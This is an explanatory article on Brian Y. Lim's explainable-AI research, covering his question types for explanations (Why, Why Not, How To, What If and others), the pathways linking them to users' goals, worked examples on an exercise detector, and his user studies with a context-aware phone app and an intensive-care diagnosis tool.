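# Brian Y. Lim on Matching Types of AI Explanation to Users' Goals

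## What questions can a user ask of an AI system?

Explainable AI (XAI) covers the methods that make an AI system's behaviour understandable to people. These methods produce very different explanations. If a model turns down a bank customer's loan application, one method might give the income at which the model would have approved it, while another might give a bar chart of how much income, age and debt each pushed the model towards refusal. Researchers have built many such methods, but Wang, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Designing Theory-Driven User-Centric Explainable AI*, found little justification in the literature for choosing one kind of explanation over another.

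Brian Y. Lim, a co-author of that paper, is an associate professor of computer science at the National University of Singapore, where he leads the NUS Ubicomp Lab. According to his NUS profile, *Brian Lim Youliang*, he earned his doctorate in human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon University in 2012.

Lim argues that the choice of explanation should depend on what the user wants it for. Lim, Yang and colleagues (2019) make this argument most fully in *Why these Explanations?*. A user's explanation goal may be to find the cause of a surprising output, to learn how the system behaves in general, or to predict and control what it does next. Each goal calls for certain ways of reasoning, and each way of reasoning needs particular information. Lim and his co-authors sort that information into intelligibility types, which are kinds of explanation defined by the user question they answer,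 such as Why or What If. In their terms, a pathway links a goal to a way of reasoning, and then to an intelligibility type that supports it. *Why these Explanations?* is a position paper with no experiment of its own, and it bases these connections on reasoning from research in philosophy, psychology and AI.

### The problem with software that senses

The question types are older than most of today's XAI techniques. They come from research on context-aware applications, which sense a user's situation and act on it without waiting for a command. Lim's 2012 dissertation, *Improving Understanding and Trust with Intelligibility in Context-Aware Applications*, gives the example of a phone application that recognises a conversation and suppresses incoming calls. Users have no reason to think about the application's sensors or model until it behaves oddly, and then they see only the result, such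 as a call that didn't ring, and not the data that led to it. Lim worried that these users would come to mistrust the application, misuse it or give it up.

Bellotti and Edwards, two researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, had already named the missing property in *Intelligibility and Accountability* (2001). They argued that context-aware systems must be intelligible, meaning that a system can show people what information it holds, how it arrived at that information and what action it is taking as a result. Their everyday example is a thermostat that displays the temperature it is set to maintain, so a person in a hot room who sees a reasonable setting can work out that the air conditioner has a fault. If the thermostat were hidden or had no display, the cooling might function just as well, but the person could no longer diagnose a fault or easily correct it. Bellotti and Edwards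 also doubted that designers could ever model human intentions well enough for software to act alone. They thought people would have to keep making the decisions, and would need to see what the software had inferred in order to do so.

### From five questions to eight

Lim, Anind Dey and Daniel Avrahami turned this general requirement into specific questions in a 2009 paper, *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems*. They used five:

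- What did the system do?
- Why did it do that?
- Why did it not do something else?
- What would it do if conditions were different? (What If)
- How can the user get it to do a particular thing? (How To)

Another study by Lim and Dey that year found that people ask context-aware applications a wider range of questions. In 2010 they presented the Intelligibility Toolkit, software that lets developers generate explanations automatically instead of writing them by hand for each application. It supports eight types of explanation, the original five plus Inputs, Outputs and Certainty.

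Lim and Dey (2011) first used the toolkit in a realistic phone application in *Design of an Intelligible Mobile Context-Aware Application*. They built Laksa, a prototype that tells friends, family and coworkers whether someone is available. It infers this from the person's location, movement, surrounding sound, ringer setting and calendar, and from who is asking. A user picks one of these factors and then a question from a menu. Lim and Dey added a ninth entry, Description, because most phone owners don't understand terms such as "spectral entropy", which they renamed "pitch pureness". They also left some questions out. Users can ask What If about overall availability but not about sound, since nobody can usefully decide to change the entropy of the noise around them.

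The 2019 list again has eight entries: *Inputs*, *Outputs*, *Certainty*, *Why*, *Why Not*, *How To*, *What If* and *When*. It has no separate entry for *What* because *Outputs* now covers both the current result and the alternatives. *Certainty* has a broader meaning than before, and *When* has a new meaning.

### One reading, eight answers

A simplified version of the exercise detector from the 2009 experiments is enough to define all eight questions. A wearable device measures Body Temperature, Heart Rate and Pace, each as a small whole number on an arbitrary scale. It reports "exercising" if Pace is above 3 and Heart Rate is above 1, or if Body Temperature is above 5 and Heart Rate is above 3. Otherwise it reports "not exercising". In this example, Body Temperature is 4, Heart Rate is 3 and Pace is 2. Neither condition holds, so the device reports "not exercising". The Certainty figure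 is an assumption.

| Type | What the user asks | Answer for this reading |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | What values is the device using? | Body Temperature 4, Heart Rate 3, Pace 2 |
| Outputs | What is the result, and what else could it be? | "Not exercising"; the alternative is "exercising" |
| Certainty | How likely is the result to be right? | 90% |
| Why | Why did these values lead to this result? | Pace is not above 3 and Body Temperature is not above 5 |
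| Why Not | Why is the result not "exercising"? | Pace is not above 3 |
| How To | What would make the result "exercising"? | Pace above 3 with Heart Rate above 1, or Body Temperature above 5 with Heart Rate above 3 |
| What If | What would the result be if Pace were 4? | "Exercising" |
| When | What is an example of a case with the result "exercising"? | Body Temperature 6, Heart Rate 7, Pace 8 |

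Some of these questions are similar. Lim and colleagues point out that a person who asks "why?" may only want the Inputs, to check whether the sensors picked up something strange. A Why explanation includes only the input values that determined the result, which in this example are two of the three.

Why Not is narrower still. It calls for a contrastive explanation, which explains why one outcome (the fact) occurred instead of another (the foil). Here the fact is "not exercising" and the foil is "exercising", and the answer includes only the values that separate the two. The same answer can be restated as advice, since raising Pace above 3 will change the output. That makes it a counterfactual explanation, which describes the changes to the inputs that would have produced a different output. For this reason, Lim and colleagues treat a Why Not answer in the form of a rule as essentially a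 How To answer for one case. How To also has a general form, the full set of conditions in the table, which holds for any reading.

Certainty originally meant a model's confidence in its current output. The 2019 definition covers three probabilities, because Lim's group had found that people reason with all of them. In the exercise example, the prior probability is how often the wearer is not exercising in general, say 70% of the time. A conditional probability uses only some of the inputs, and might be 85% for all moments when Pace is 3 or below. The posterior probability uses the whole reading and is the 90% in the table. A wearer who saw only the 90% would not know that the probability was already 70% before the device measured anything.

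In Lim's dissertation, When referred to the time at which the system made its inference, so the answer would have been something like "at 10:42". In 2019 it was redefined as a request for an example, a complete case in which a given outcome occurs. The name may cause some confusion, since Laksa's menu had phrased How To as "when would this context take value Y?" How To gives conditions, and the user has to imagine cases that meet them. When gives a case instead, and the user has to work out what it has in common with others. The system also supplies the values in that case, whereas the user sets them in What If.

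### Getting the answers out of a decision tree

Inputs and Outputs need only a display. The explanations of how a system reached its output take more work, and Lim, Dey and Avrahami generated theirs from a decision tree, a model that tests one input at a time and branches on each result until it arrives at an output. The exercise detector fits into a small one:

- Pace above 3, Heart Rate above 1: "exercising"
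- Pace above 3, Heart Rate 1 or below: "not exercising"
- Pace 3 or below, Body Temperature above 5, Heart Rate above 3: "exercising"
- Pace 3 or below, Body Temperature above 5, Heart Rate 3 or below: "not exercising"
- Pace 3 or below, Body Temperature 5 or below: "not exercising"

To answer a Why question, the algorithm follows the current reading down the tree and collects the tests along the way. The example reading ends on the last path, so the answer mentions Pace and Body Temperature. It omits Heart Rate because the tree never tests it on that path.

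What If is simpler still. The algorithm runs the user's chosen values through the tree and reports the result. With Pace at 4, the reading follows the first path and the output is "exercising". With Body Temperature at 6 instead, it follows the fourth path and the output stays the same, because a Heart Rate of 3 is not above 3. This method doesn't require knowing the tree's structure, so it would work on any model a user can run.

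To answer How To, the algorithm gathers every path that ends in the desired output. Two paths end in "exercising". The tests within a path join with "and", the paths themselves join with "or", and the result is the rule that defined the device in the first place. (The third path also has a test for Pace of 3 or below, but that can go: a reading with a higher Pace and a Heart Rate above 3 counts as exercise anyway.)

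To answer a Why Not question, the algorithm checks which tests the current reading fails on each path to the alternative output. On the first path, the reading passes the Heart Rate test but fails the Pace test, because Pace is 2. On the third, it fails both the Body Temperature and Heart Rate tests. A full answer would list the failures on both paths, but for a tree with dozens of paths, such a list would be too long to read. The 2009 algorithm therefore reports only the path with the fewest failed tests, which gives "Pace is not above 3".

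The shortcut keeps answers brief, but the answer with the fewest differences is not always the most useful. Someone lifting weights cannot do much about Pace, so the longer path through a higher temperature and heart rate would be a better answer, but the algorithm leaves it out. Lim and Dey made a similar trade-off in Laksa, where they gave fewer and shorter reasons, which made explanations easier to understand but somewhat less complete.

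### Rules and feature attributions

Every answer drawn from the tree is a rule explanation, which states the input thresholds for an output. Feature attribution, a different form that is very popular according to Lim and colleagues, scores how much each input pushed the system towards its output. Both can answer the question Why, but their answers for the same reading can be quite different.

One standard way to calculate the scores is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. It needs a reference reading for comparison. Take one that counts as exercise, with Body Temperature 6, Heart Rate 5 and Pace 5, and change its values one at a time into those of the actual reading (4, 3 and 2). At some point the output flips to "not exercising", and the input that changed at that step gets the credit. There are six possible orders for the three changes. Pace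 flips the output in four of them, Body Temperature in one and Heart Rate in one. The scores are therefore:

- Pace: 4/6, or about 0.67
- Body Temperature: 1/6, or about 0.17
- Heart Rate: 1/6, or about 0.17

The scores show that Pace mattered four times as much as Body Temperature, which the Why rule ("Pace is not above 3 and Body Temperature is not above 5") does not. They also give some credit to Heart Rate, an input the rule omits. But they contain no thresholds, so a wearer with only the scores would know to look at Pace but not whether raising it from 2 to 3 would be enough. The rule shows that it would not. The scores also depend on the reference reading. If that reading had differed from the wearer's only in Pace, Pace would have received all the credit.

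This is why Lim and colleagues say that an attribution-based Why Not explanation is not very useful as a How To. They break explanations into small elements, including an input's name, its value, its attribution score and a "clause", which states that the value is above or below a threshold. Rules are made of clauses, but an attribution contains none, and redesigning its bar chart would not add any.

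The form of an explanation depends partly on the model. Laksa recognises movement with a decision tree, so it can explain movement by showing thresholds as limits on a diagram of the phone's angle. It recognises sound with a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each input as a separate piece of evidence and combines their weights, so the natural explanation is a bar chart of evidence for and against. If a user asks why the sound is not "talking", the chart shows most factors counting towards "music" and only the fluctuation in pitch counting towards speech. Where a model allows either form, a designer has to know which one people understand better, and Lim's group was still comparing the two in *Rules or Weights?* (2026).

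## Which explanation suits which goal, and why?

Lim's first answer came from a theory of how people use everyday objects. Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist who writes about design, described two gaps between a person and a machine. The gulf of evaluation is the difficulty of working out what state the machine is in and whether it has done what the person wanted. The gulf of execution is the difficulty of working out which action will produce a desired result. In 2009 Lim, Dey and Avrahami used these two gulfs to sort their five questions. What, Why and Why Not help with evaluation, since they concern something the system has already done, while What If and How To help with execution.

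This gives each question a broad purpose but doesn't explain how users reason from the answer to that purpose. Lim and Dey's later studies made the omission harder to ignore, because people used different explanations for the same task. For example, to find out how a phone application would behave in a new situation, a user could ask What If, or could actually create the situation and then read the Why explanation.

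### Looking for reasons behind the list

By 2019 Lim's group thought the whole field had this problem. Wang and colleagues objected that designers were choosing explanations from taxonomies or because a technique was popular. Taxonomies, including Lim and Dey's own, came mostly from limited studies of what users ask for. Such studies can show that users want an explanation without showing why it would help. Reviews of psychology and philosophy went deeper, but designers had no clear way to use them to choose a particular feature for a particular user.

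The framework was meant to supply that link, and it relies on standard ideas about reasoning. Deduction goes from premises to a conclusion, induction from observations to a generalisation, abduction from an observation to its most likely explanation, and analogy from one case to another. In the hypothetico-deductive method, which Karl Popper used to describe science, a person forms a hypothesis, deduces what else should be true and looks for evidence against it.

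Wang and colleagues first reviewed existing XAI techniques, then asked which theories of reasoning would justify them and refined the connections over several rounds. Starting from the techniques and searching philosophy and psychology for justifications will probably turn up one for most of them, so a pathway's existence is weak evidence that the explanation works.

### The eight pathways

Lim and colleagues set out eight pathways, grouped under three goals.

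| Goal | Explanation | How the user reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Find and filter causes | Inputs | Notices an odd value and forms a hypothesis |
| Find and filter causes | Why | Picks out the most influential inputs, or traces the rule that applied |
| Find and filter causes | Why Not | Contrasts the fact with the foil |
| Generalise and learn | Certainty | Uses induction from how likely an outcome is |
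| Generalise and learn | When | Uses analogy from an example |
| Predict and control | How To, as a full set of rules | Deduces the output for any reading |
| Predict and control | How To, for one case | Works out which change would alter the output |
| Predict and control | What If | Simulates the result of chosen values |

The pathways don't match the eight types one for one: How To appears twice and Outputs not at all.

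Suppose a woman is jogging and her exercise detector reports "not exercising", on the same reading as in the earlier example. If she looks at the Inputs, she may notice that a Pace of 2 is strangely low for a jog and suspect a loose sensor. Lim and colleagues concede that this is inefficient, because nothing in the list directs her to Pace. But it leaves her free to form her own hypotheses. Why and Why Not explanations narrow her search. For Why Not, a large difference in attribution scores can draw her attention to an input, but Lim and colleagues consider rules more actionable because rules include thresholds.

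If she wants to learn how the detector behaves in general, she can reason by induction from the three probabilities that Certainty covers. Reasoning by analogy is simpler but narrower, since she studies one case at a time. The system might show her a prototype, which is a typical case of an outcome, or a "critique" example, which has the desired outcome but lies close to the boundary. For "exercising", a critique example could be Body Temperature 4, Heart Rate 2 and Pace 4, because lowering Heart Rate or Pace by one point would change the result. A counter-example resembles her current reading but has a different output, such as her current reading with Pace changed to 4.

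To predict what the detector will report, she can read all of its rules and deduce the result, which is easy with two rules and tedious with many. To change the current output, she needs only the counterfactual for her case, which is to raise Pace above 3. She can also test her own values with What If. The psychologists Robert Hoffman and Gary Klein call this transfactual reasoning, because it is about what would happen next, whereas counterfactual reasoning is about what would have happened.

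Lim and colleagues also list transparency, better decisions, debugging and moderated trust as goals. They do not work out pathways for any of these.

### Trust, debugging and biased decisions

The companion paper by Wang and colleagues covers some of this ground, with medical diagnosis as its main example. It attributes excessive trust to users overestimating the AI's accuracy. It proposes showing Inputs, Outputs and Certainty so that users can trust the system when appropriate, or trust only some parts of it. This depends on the stated confidence being accurate. A model that is wrong half the time when it reports 90% confidence would make the problem worse. The paper's brief advice on debugging is that the system should have features that let a technical expert correct the model once a user notices faulty reasoning.

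Wang and colleagues have much more to offer on errors in human judgement. People often decide by quick mental shortcuts, which help an experienced doctor to recognise an illness but can also mislead. Lighthall and colleagues, writing about intensive care, had already gathered advice for doctors on avoiding such errors. Wang and colleagues took four biases, out of more than 50 known ones, and turned the advice into features of an interface:

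- Representativeness bias: a doctor sees a resemblance to one illness and overlooks another that fits better. The system can show prototype patients for each diagnosis and how similar each is to the current patient.
- Availability bias: memorable or unusual illnesses seem more common than they are. The system can show how common each diagnosis is, which is its prior probability and not the model's confidence.
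- Anchoring bias: a doctor fixes on an early idea and stops looking. The system can show how the findings count towards several diagnoses. It can also offer How To rules and What If tests, so that the doctor can see how easily the favoured diagnosis would change.
- Confirmation bias: a doctor collects evidence for a favoured diagnosis and neglects the alternatives. The system can show the findings before its own diagnosis, along with the prior probability.

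The advice to show findings first goes against the common design practice of starting with a simple summary and leaving the details for those who ask. Wang and colleagues base the advice on research into how doctors think. Experts tend to reason forward from observations to a diagnosis, while novices tend to pick a diagnosis and then look for findings that match, which leads to more errors. But Wang and colleagues' "findings" include input attributions as well as raw values, and an attribution is always a score for a particular output. A chart of what pushed the model towards heart disease therefore reveals the diagnosis the interface was supposed to withhold, a problem that showing only raw vital signs would avoid.

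There is some evidence that prior probabilities would help, but only partly. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a review of research on how people explain things to each other, describes experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo. She asked people to explain a patient's symptoms by either one disease or several. They preferred the single disease. Telling them how common each disease was weakened this preference but didn't eliminate it, even when the combination was more likely. The experiments tested a preference for simple explanations, not availability bias, but they suggest that people don't fully correct their judgement when they see the probabilities.

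A handout from Lim's lab, *XAI Framework of Reasoned Explanations*, condenses the method into three steps: developers identify their users' goals and likely biases, choose explanations linked to those goals and biases, and combine the results in one interface. The last step may be the hardest, because the remedy for excessive trust requires showing the system's output, while the remedy for confirmation bias requires hiding it until the doctor has seen the findings. The order of presentation therefore matters a lot.

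Wang and colleagues also doubt that much of the framework applies when AI acts as a kind of sensor, for example to recognise physical activity, because users may only want to inspect and debug it. Such systems would include the exercise detector and probably much of the context-aware software for which Lim and Dey first devised their questions.

### Do the goals and types stay apart?

The general idea that goals should guide explanations has some support from psychology. Miller describes an experiment in which Vasilyeva and colleagues gave people different tasks about organisms, such as finding the causes of a trait or sorting organisms into groups. People rated an explanation more highly when it was the kind that fitted their task. However, the experiment didn't test any of the eight pathways. Its kinds of explanation came from Aristotle's four types of cause, and it measured what people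 liked, not how well they performed.

The three goals also overlap. Miller treats learning as the main purpose of explanation and says people learn in order to predict and control. Wang and colleagues follow him and treat prediction as part of generalising, whereas the workshop paper makes it a separate goal. If the jogger has learned from examples how her detector behaves, she can already predict its output, so it isn't clear why When explanations should belong to learning and What If explanations to prediction. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, found that prototypes helped people predict what a model would do after a change to its input, which gives some reason to doubt the division.

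Lim and colleagues group prediction and control together, but the two may be easier to separate than that suggests. *Rules or Weights?* tests prediction through forward simulation, in which a person predicts the AI's output from the inputs. It tests control through counterfactual simulation, in which the person changes an input to change the output. Someone could do well on the first test just by knowing that very low readings always mean "not exercising", without knowing any threshold that would help with the second.

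Anchors are well suited to prediction but are a poor guide to control, even though Lim and colleagues recommend them for producing How To counterfactuals. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, define an anchor as a rule under which the output almost always stays the same (they use 95% of similar cases), whatever happens to the other inputs. For the jogger's reading, "Pace 3 or below and Body Temperature 5 or below" is an anchor for "not exercising". If her Body Temperature rises to 6, the anchor no longer applies, but the output is still "not exercising" because her Heart Rate is only 3. Ribeiro and colleagues make the same point about their own text example, where a user doesn't have enough information to know what the model will do once the anchor's conditions fail.

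Why Not and How To also may not be two separate types, since they overlap for a single case. Miller distinguishes the foil, which is a different outcome, from the counterfactual, in which the causes are different. A Why Not question contains a foil, and its answer can supply a counterfactual. The two types differ when nobody can change the inputs. In Miller's example, a program labels an animal in an image as a spider and not a beetle because it has eight legs, where a beetle has six. That is a good answer to Why Not, but it doesn't help with How To because nobody can change how many legs the animal has.

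### Is a contrast enough?

Miller makes the broader claim that people who ask why something happened usually want a contrastive explanation, even if they don't mention a foil. For example, "because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason for both. When a user doesn't state the foil, the system has to ask for it or guess it.

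Lim and colleagues accept most of this, which is why they give so much weight to Why Not. But if people needed only a contrast, Inputs and Why would add little for someone looking for a cause. Wang and colleagues reply, based partly on their sessions with clinicians, that a contrastive explanation may only suggest possible causes. Users still have to decide which is most likely, and they need explanations that help them form and test hypotheses.

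For example, the jogger learns from "Pace is not above 3" which input to check, but not whether the sensor is loose or the threshold is too high for a slow jog. To find out, she needs the Inputs so she can compare the recorded Pace with her actual speed.

Miller's review also challenges the Certainty pathway. He concludes that probabilities "probably don't matter" much in explanations, because people want causes. A student who asks why they got 50% in an exam won't be satisfied to hear that most of the class did too. This is a good objection to using Certainty to explain a single output, but Lim and colleagues assign Certainty to learning how a system generally behaves, where frequencies are part of what the user wants to know.

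### Can feature attributions support prediction and control?

The boldest claim in the workshop paper is that its authors know of no feature attribution that serves the goal of prediction and control. They argue that attributions tend not to be actionable, but cite no study in support.

A hypothetical second exercise detector shows this for control. It is identical to the first except that it requires Pace above 4 instead of above 3. With the reference reading from the earlier Shapley calculation, both detectors get the same scores, because the calculation uses only Pace values of 2 and 5, where the detectors give the same results. But if the jogger raises Pace to 4, only the original detector switches to "exercising", and she can't tell from the scores which detector she has.

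Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a much more general result. It covers attribution methods with two properties:

- Completeness: the scores add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], where f(x) is the model's output for the current case and E[f(X)] is its average output over the reference cases.
- Linearity: if a model just adds up a separate effect for each input, an input's score depends only on its own effect.

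SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, and Integrated Gradients, another common method, have both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that for reasonably flexible models, such as neural networks, these scores can be no better than random guessing at predicting the effect of changing an input. Increasing an input with a positive score may lower the output, and an input with a score of zero may still matter. There are exceptions, such as linear models, for which most attribution methods give the right answer. But Bilodeau and colleagues found that, in general, running the model repeatedly with different inputs can work better. This is essentially What If, so their result supports that pathway as well as the doubt about attributions.

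Rules may be better than attributions for prediction, but attributions can still help, so the claim goes too far. Hase and Bansal found that LIME, an attribution method that scores inputs by fitting a simple weighted sum to the model's behaviour near one case, helped people predict a model's output on tabular data. In an earlier user study by Ribeiro and colleagues, people predicted more precisely and with less effort with anchors, which are a type of rule, than with linear explanations such as LIME's. Ribeiro and colleagues think this is because users can't tell which other cases a linear explanation applies to. For example, LIME may correctly score "not" as positive in a film review that says "not bad", and a reader may then wrongly expect "not" to be positive in "not good".

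An attribution's usefulness also depends on how it divides up the input. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested this on three language models that answered questions about short passages. They put the attributions into words and gave them to another model, GPT-5-mini, which had to predict each model's answer to a new question about the same passage. Exact predictions rose by about 10 to 17 percentage points when the explanation named the most influential sentence, but changed by roughly one point at most when it named the most influential word. Because an AI made these predictions, people might benefit less or more. GPT-5-mini also never had to find a change that would alter an answer. On that task, *Rules or Weights?* maintains the position of Lim's group that weights are not actionable for changing a decision, although they were the most helpful form of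 explanation on one of its two datasets.

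## What did Lim's user studies find from 2009 to 2019?

Lim had been testing explanations on people for ten years when he and his co-authors set out their pathways in 2019. Their argument started with his early studies, although those came too soon to test the pathways. The studies recorded which explanations people wanted, which ones they used and, in one experiment, which ones taught them most.

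### Learning how a system works

That experiment is in *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems*, the 2009 paper in which Lim, Dey and Avrahami introduced their five questions. In the second of its two experiments, 158 people studied examples of an abstract system, so everyday knowledge helped little in guessing its rules. One group saw only the examples. Each of the other four groups also received one type of explanation: Why, Why Not, How To or What If. Lim and his co-authors then tested how well everyone understood the system.

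People given Why explanations scored 80.0% and people given Why Not explanations scored 74.2%, compared with 61.7% for those given no explanation. People given What If explanations did no better than those given none. People given Why explanations also reported trusting the system more. Each of the five groups had about 32 people, so the 18-point advantage of Why over no explanation is much more reliable than its six-point lead over Why Not.

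These results don't fit the 2019 pathways well. Lim and colleagues recommend Why and Why Not for finding causes, but the participants were learning how a system behaves, a goal for which they recommend Certainty and When. Why probably succeeded because each answer reveals part of the system's rule, so a person who reads enough of them can piece together most of it. A What If answer reveals only an output, and the user still has to work out the rule.

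Lim, Dey and Avrahami acknowledged that their participants did not have the differing goals of real users. Everyone was learning the system for a test. The experiment can therefore rank explanations for that purpose, but it can't show whether the ranking would change for another. Showing a change would take an experiment with at least two goals, in which the explanation that worked best for one did worse for the other. Lim's group did not run such an experiment in this period.

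### What people ask for, and what they want when offered

In *Assessing Demand for Intelligibility in Context-Aware Applications*, also from 2009, Lim and Dey described scenarios with four context-aware applications and asked people what they would want to know. In the first survey, 250 people asked questions in their own words. Why questions came up 19.0% of the time, Why Not questions 8.2%, Certainty questions 1.7% and What If questions 0.5%.

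Certainty and What If may still be worth building despite these figures. In the second survey, Lim and Dey offered the types of explanation to 610 people, who showed interest in kinds of information that hardly anyone had requested unprompted. People may not think to ask for information if they don't know a system can provide it. "Why?" is also an ordinary question in conversation, whereas few people are used to asking a machine how confident it is.

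Users' demand for explanations also depended on whether the application had behaved inappropriately, how critical its task was and how much it relied on outside data. This makes sense because users have little reason to question an application that works, and more reason if a mistake would be serious or the data came from a source they can't check.

Users could nevertheless give explanations lower ratings when they want them more. Someone whose application has just made a serious mistake wants an explanation more than a satisfied user does, but is also harder to please and may find the same few lines of text inadequate. A low rating is therefore weak evidence that a designer chose the wrong type of explanation, because it may reflect the circumstances in which the user needed one.

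The surveys support part of Lim's later position, since they show that no single explanation suits every situation. But those situations differ mostly in the application and its behaviour, not in the user's goal. Someone faced with a critical error might want to find its cause, prevent it from recurring or decide whether to keep using the application, and counting requests doesn't show which.

### Explaining a system that is often unsure

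The experiment and the surveys did not show whether explanations would help if the system itself was unreliable. Lim and Dey (2011) tested this in *Investigating intelligibility for uncertain context-aware applications*, a large controlled study of two applications, one that senses location and one that recognises sound. They varied how certain the applications were and measured people's understanding and opinions of them.

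Explanations helped when certainty was high. When an application behaved appropriately but displayed low certainty, they did harm by making people think less of it. In their 2019 paper, Wang and colleagues describe the effect on trust more favourably, saying that people should not trust a system that performs poorly and that explanations showing low confidence can reduce their trust further.

Whether this counts as harm depends on the purpose of the explanation. If an application is right only 60% of the time, a user who sees that figure should be wary of the application even after a correct answer. A company that wants people to like its product would consider the lower opinion a failure, but a designer who wants users to trust the product only as much as it deserves would consider it a success. The result is a problem for any simple match between goals and explanation types. The same explanation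 can raise or lower trust depending on how good the model is, so a designer can't predict its effect from the user's goal alone.

### One fault, several questions

In their 2011 study, Lim and Dey used Laksa, the phone application that reports whether someone is available, to watch people choose explanations for themselves. They recruited 13 people, one of whom left after the training session. Only one participant had training in a computer-related field. Sessions averaged two and a half hours, and each person went through three to six of the seven scenarios while thinking aloud.

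The participants acted out the scenarios around a university campus, such as looking for a book on a low library shelf and riding a stationary bicycle in a gym. Laksa's readings came from earlier recordings of people doing the same things, so the researchers could control what Laksa got right and wrong. The participants used a tablet version, which made it easier to see what they were doing.

Participants' choice of explanations changed with their purpose. When exploring the application, they tried every type. Two used What If to check that family members could still reach them in an emergency. When they looked up a friend, most read only the Inputs and made up a story to explain them. One man saw that his friend's phone was lying flat and guessed the friend was asleep or eating. Participants used explanations most when Laksa did something unexpected.

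This is some of the best early evidence for Lim's general idea, because the same people with the same menu wanted different things at different times. But within a single purpose, their choices varied a lot. In the library scenario, a coworker's call rang out loudly while the participant was searching for a book. Laksa had shown the participant as available because it wrongly placed them in a nearby office. Everyone had the same fault to find, and they went about it in several ways:

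| Question | What participants did in the library scenario |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Two people read the list of current values and quickly saw that the location was wrong |
| Why Not | Three people asked why the location was not "library", and got a map comparing their estimated position with the library's |
| How To | One woman looked up the conditions for being "semi-available" and checked them herself |
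| What If | One woman entered the correct location and a silent ringer, got the status she expected and could infer that the rule was sound but a sensor reading was wrong |

The woman who used What If was looking for a cause, although the 2019 pathways assign What If to prediction and control. She reasoned well, because she had a hypothesis about where the fault lay and her test distinguished a bad rule from a bad reading.

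The woman who used How To was less successful. She had to compare three conditions with her situation, whereas a Why Not explanation would have shown her just the relevant one. She then noticed "library" among the conditions and took it to mean that Laksa had located her correctly. Lim and Dey saw many participants make this kind of comparison themselves, often switching between How To and Inputs. One man realised only after several scenarios that Why Not gave him much the same information with less effort.

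People don't necessarily choose the explanation that would help them most. Some started with Why because they were thinking "why", and one worked through the questions in menu order. One disliked the number of negatives in the Why Not explanations. Users could also make mistakes with What If, because they had to set every value correctly. Another participant, in the library scenario, forgot to change the location from the office, which defeated the purpose of the test.

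Certainty was popular because it was a single number, although almost nobody had asked for it in the 2009 survey. Its simplicity also made it easy to misuse. In one scenario, Laksa misclassified a friend's conversation as music with 93% certainty. One man accepted the result because of that figure and was confused to learn that it was wrong. In a different scenario, another participant checked the alternatives, saw an 8% chance of talking beside a 73% chance of music, and became hesitant about contacting the friend. Both used Certainty to judge a single output rather than to learn how the system behaves in general.

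The library scenario also showed that people can draw opposite conclusions from the same explanation, depending on what they already believe about the technology. All the participants blamed Laksa when they saw the wrong status. Then they learned that the cause was imprecise location sensing in two places close together. Three forgave Laksa because they now understood how hard its task was. Two judged it more harshly because they wrongly expected indoor sensing to be as precise as GPS. Lim and Dey call explanations a "double-edged sword" for this reason.

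The study observed twelve people in staged situations, so it can't establish how common these behaviors are, and Lim and Dey call their results suggestive. But a few clear cases are enough to show that people can use different explanations for one task. Lim and Dey also warn that making explanations easier to use may not be the best way to improve understanding.

Lim and Dey proposed replacing the menu with a guided sequence, an idea that came from a participant who suggested a flow chart. Users would first see the result and its certainty. They could then ask Why, look at the Inputs or see how likely the alternatives were. If they still wanted to know why something else hadn't happened, they could ask Why Not or compare How To with the Inputs. The sequence kept both of the strategies Lim and Dey had observed, including the laborious one.

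*Evaluating Intelligibility Usage and Usefulness in a Context-Aware Application* (Lim and Dey, 2013) again examined how people use such explanations and whether they benefit. According to Wang and colleagues, Lim and Dey learned after 2009 that users have different strategies for checking a model's behaviour, so they ask different questions in pursuit of the same goal. Lim's dissertation, *Improving Understanding and Trust with Intelligibility in Context-Aware Applications*, concluded overall that people are willing to use well-designed explanations, and that using them can improve people's understanding and trust.

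### Fourteen clinicians and an intensive-care tool

In the last study of the decade, the first to start from the new framework, Wang and colleagues built a tool that diagnoses intensive-care patients from their first 24 hours of vital signs. They chose explanations meant to counter the framework's four biases. They trained the model, a large collection of decision trees, on a real hospital dataset. Its 833 inputs were seven statistics calculated over seven time windows for each of 17 vital signs. An explanation with 833 entries would be too long to read, so most of the displays grouped the entries by vital sign.

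Fourteen clinicians from a local hospital tried the tool in separate sessions of about half an hour. They diagnosed one or two patients while thinking aloud, and could use as much of the display as they liked. They were aged 24 to 29, with 2.9 years of work experience on average and about two months on rotation in intensive care.

Most of the clinicians avoided the AI's diagnosis at first because they didn't yet trust its accuracy and knew that seeing its answer might bias their own. One wanted to form a list of possible diagnoses before the system could influence him, so he started with the vital signs and their attributions. Only one clinician looked at the system's predicted diagnoses first. He did this with his second patient, because the system had been right about his first, and he reached the wrong conclusions.

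This supports the advice to show findings before the diagnosis, which is the opposite of the order Lim and Dey had proposed for Laksa. Both orders may be right for their own users. Someone deciding whether to call a friend needs a quick answer, while a doctor has the training and a good reason to reach an independent one. But one clinician's mistake isn't strong evidence that seeing the prediction first causes errors. Wang and colleagues had no comparison group and too few cases to measure accuracy.

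After forming their own view, the clinicians combined several of the AI's explanations to look for alternatives. When the AI predicted a higher risk of a disease than they expected, some went back to the vital signs to look for a reason. Others noticed a vital sign with a surprisingly high attribution and used it to think of another diagnosis. Some tested whether a prediction would hold if the values changed, or skimmed the counterfactual rules for anything unexpected. Three wanted to see past patients with similar symptoms, though not necessarily the same diagnosis. They had little use for the tool's similarity score because they didn't trust its basis, and preferred to compare the patients' values themselves.

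One clinician pointed out that nobody can change a patient's history, but she still found counterfactuals useful because they helped her rank the possible diagnoses. The jogger, by contrast, reads a counterfactual to learn what to change. The framework's remedy for anchoring bias allows for the clinician's use, but the eight pathways list How To only under prediction and control.

The clinicians also wanted information that the designers had not provided. They found general figures on how common a disease is less useful than figures for patients like the one in front of them. They asked for examination notes and heart recordings to check the model's conclusions, even when the model had not used them. Attributions sometimes confused them. One clinician saw systolic and diastolic blood pressure shown with opposite effects on heart attack risk and thought this was a contradiction.

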